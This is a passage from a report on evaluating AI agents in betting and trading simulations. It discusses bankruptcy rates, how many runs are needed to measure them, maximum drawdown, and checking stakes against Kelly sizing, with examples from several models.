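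An average balance can also hide bankruptcies. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished the football season with about a third of its bankroll on average, but three of its five runs ended with nothing, so its median result was a total loss. Under the log-wealth reward, a single bankruptcy makes the average reward negative infinity, whatever happens in the other runs. Evaluators should therefore report how often an agent goes bankrupt as well as its average return.

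Measuring how often an agent goes bankrupt takes far more runs than researchers usually make. At the 95% confidence level, five runs without a bankruptcy are consistent with a bankruptcy rate as high as 45%, and three runs with a rate as high as 63%. As with the drone's rare crashes, ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 independent runs without a bankruptcy. These would cost about $600,000, based on Grady and colleagues' estimate of about $2,000 per run for a model like GPT-5.4. The runs would also need to cover different seasons, because repeating the same season shows how much the agent's behaviour varies but not how it copes with different luck.

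The largest fall from a peak, called the *maximum drawdown*, gives some information even from one run. In Xue's five-year test on historical prices, holding the three assets returned 14.3% but lost 62.6% of its value at the worst point. A rule-based trader with position limits returned 13.6% and lost 36.6% at its worst point. A borrower who had to repay a loan during that fall could have stayed solvent with the rule-based trader but not by holding the assets, though the final balances were nearly the same.

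The most direct measure compares each stake with the agent's edge. For every bet, an evaluator can record the agent's stated probability, the odds and the share of the bankroll it risked. Comparing the stake with the Kelly stake for that probability tests the staking rule, and comparing many stated probabilities with results tests calibration. Claude staked only a quarter of the full Kelly amount on Burnley, so the bet passes the first test, but Claude's probability estimate was probably far too high. Kimi accidentally bet 98% of its bankroll, which fails the first test at any realistic probability and would have failed even if the bet had won.
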